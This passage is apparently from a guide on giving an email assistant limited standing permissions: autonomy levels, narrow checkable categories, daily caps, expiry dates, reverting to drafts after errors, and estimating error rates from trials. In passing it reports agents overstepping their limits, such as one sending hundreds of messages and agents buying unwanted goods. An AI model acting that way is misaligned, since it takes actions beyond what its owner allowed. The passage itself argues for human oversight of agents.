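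| Level | Does on its own | Asks before |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Reads and recommends | Each draft, change to a record or outward action |
| Self-directed | Reads, drafts and makes routine changes | Important changes and every outward action |
| Autonomous | All of these | Nothing, but reports afterwards |

"Draft rather than send" and "archive rather than delete" together roughly make up the middle level. An owner who wants fast replies about showroom visits can stay at that level and make an exception for those replies. She shouldn't have to choose the third level for her whole account.

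### Conditions for a standing permission

Nora could write the exception like this: "Until 31 January, offer a visit to anyone who asks to see the showroom. Reply only in their thread, use the standard text, offer two free times, and send at most five of these a day." A gatekeeper outside the model should enforce as much of this as possible.

The category should be narrow enough for a program to check. "Routine emails" is too vague, because the model would decide what counts as routine. If the emails use a standard text, the gatekeeper can confirm that the assistant filled in only the times and didn't add a price or an attachment. Nora should read that text as carefully as any other draft, because Robb's template contained his home address.

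Sending to known recipients is safer than sending to strangers, but new customers are strangers, and they most need a quick answer. Nora could let the assistant do more with people she already deals with, such as confirm or move an appointment, and let it send strangers only the standard text. Strangers can still learn something from that text about when she is in, which is one reason to offer two times rather than her whole calendar.

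A cap limits the damage if the other conditions fail. With five emails a day and an hour of harm from each, Nora would lose at most five hours a day. A cap of ten would have stopped Chris Boyd's agent long before its five-hundredth message. For purchases, Nora needs a limit on the weekly total as well as on each order, because an assistant restricted to €50 per order could still place forty orders. In a 1995 interview that Rogers quotes in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes had already mentioned agents buying things their users didn't want.

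The expiry date protects Nora if she closes the showroom or forgets she gave the permission. The permission should also end when the model changes, since the good record that justified it was the old model's.

After an error, the assistant should automatically go back to drafting that category of reply rather than sending it. A single mistake in several hundred replies may be bad luck, but going back to drafts adds only about 20 seconds of work and a delay to each reply, and it gives Nora time to find the cause. This works only if she finds out about the error. The MIT agents kept a list of automated actions for this purpose, and Nora could spend two minutes each evening reading what her assistant sent. If she finds a mistake, she can prevent the assistant from repeating it the next day.

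### Why a small inbox proves little

Before giving the permission, Nora can measure the error rate by having the assistant draft these replies and counting how many she has to correct for mistakes such as a wrong time or name, ignoring changes to the wording. She should also allow for the mistakes she misses. If she catches 70% and corrects three drafts in 300, the assistant has probably made about four errors, a rate of 1.4%. Fleming and Cohen suggested that agents estimate their own error rates by comparing their predictions with what the user actually did, and propose when to change the thresholds.

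A short trial can't show that the rate is low enough. If the assistant drafts ten replies a day for two weeks and its true error rate is 0.8%, there is about a one-in-three chance that all 140 will be correct (0.992¹⁴⁰). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.8%, Nora would need to check about 375 replies in a row without finding an error, or about 535 if she misses 30% of the errors. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 replies would almost certainly not appear in any trial she has the patience for, so she has to protect herself from it with limits.

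Those numbers apply only if later messages resemble the ones in the trial, and a bigger inbox contains different messages as well as more of them. The assistant could confuse 190 pairs of people among 20 contacts, and about two million pairs among 2,000. A test inbox usually has no angry clients, no old quotations that contradict the current one, and no attacker who knows the address. It may also fit in the context window, so the assistant never has to summarise its instructions the way Summer Yue's agent did when it reached her real mail.

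An assistant's record on an easy inbox is misleading in the same way as its record on a small one. Filing 5,000 newsletters perfectly shows almost nothing about how it would answer a customer who wants a refund. So when an owner connects a larger account or adds a new kind of message, she should start again with drafts, even if the assistant hasn't made a mistake in months.
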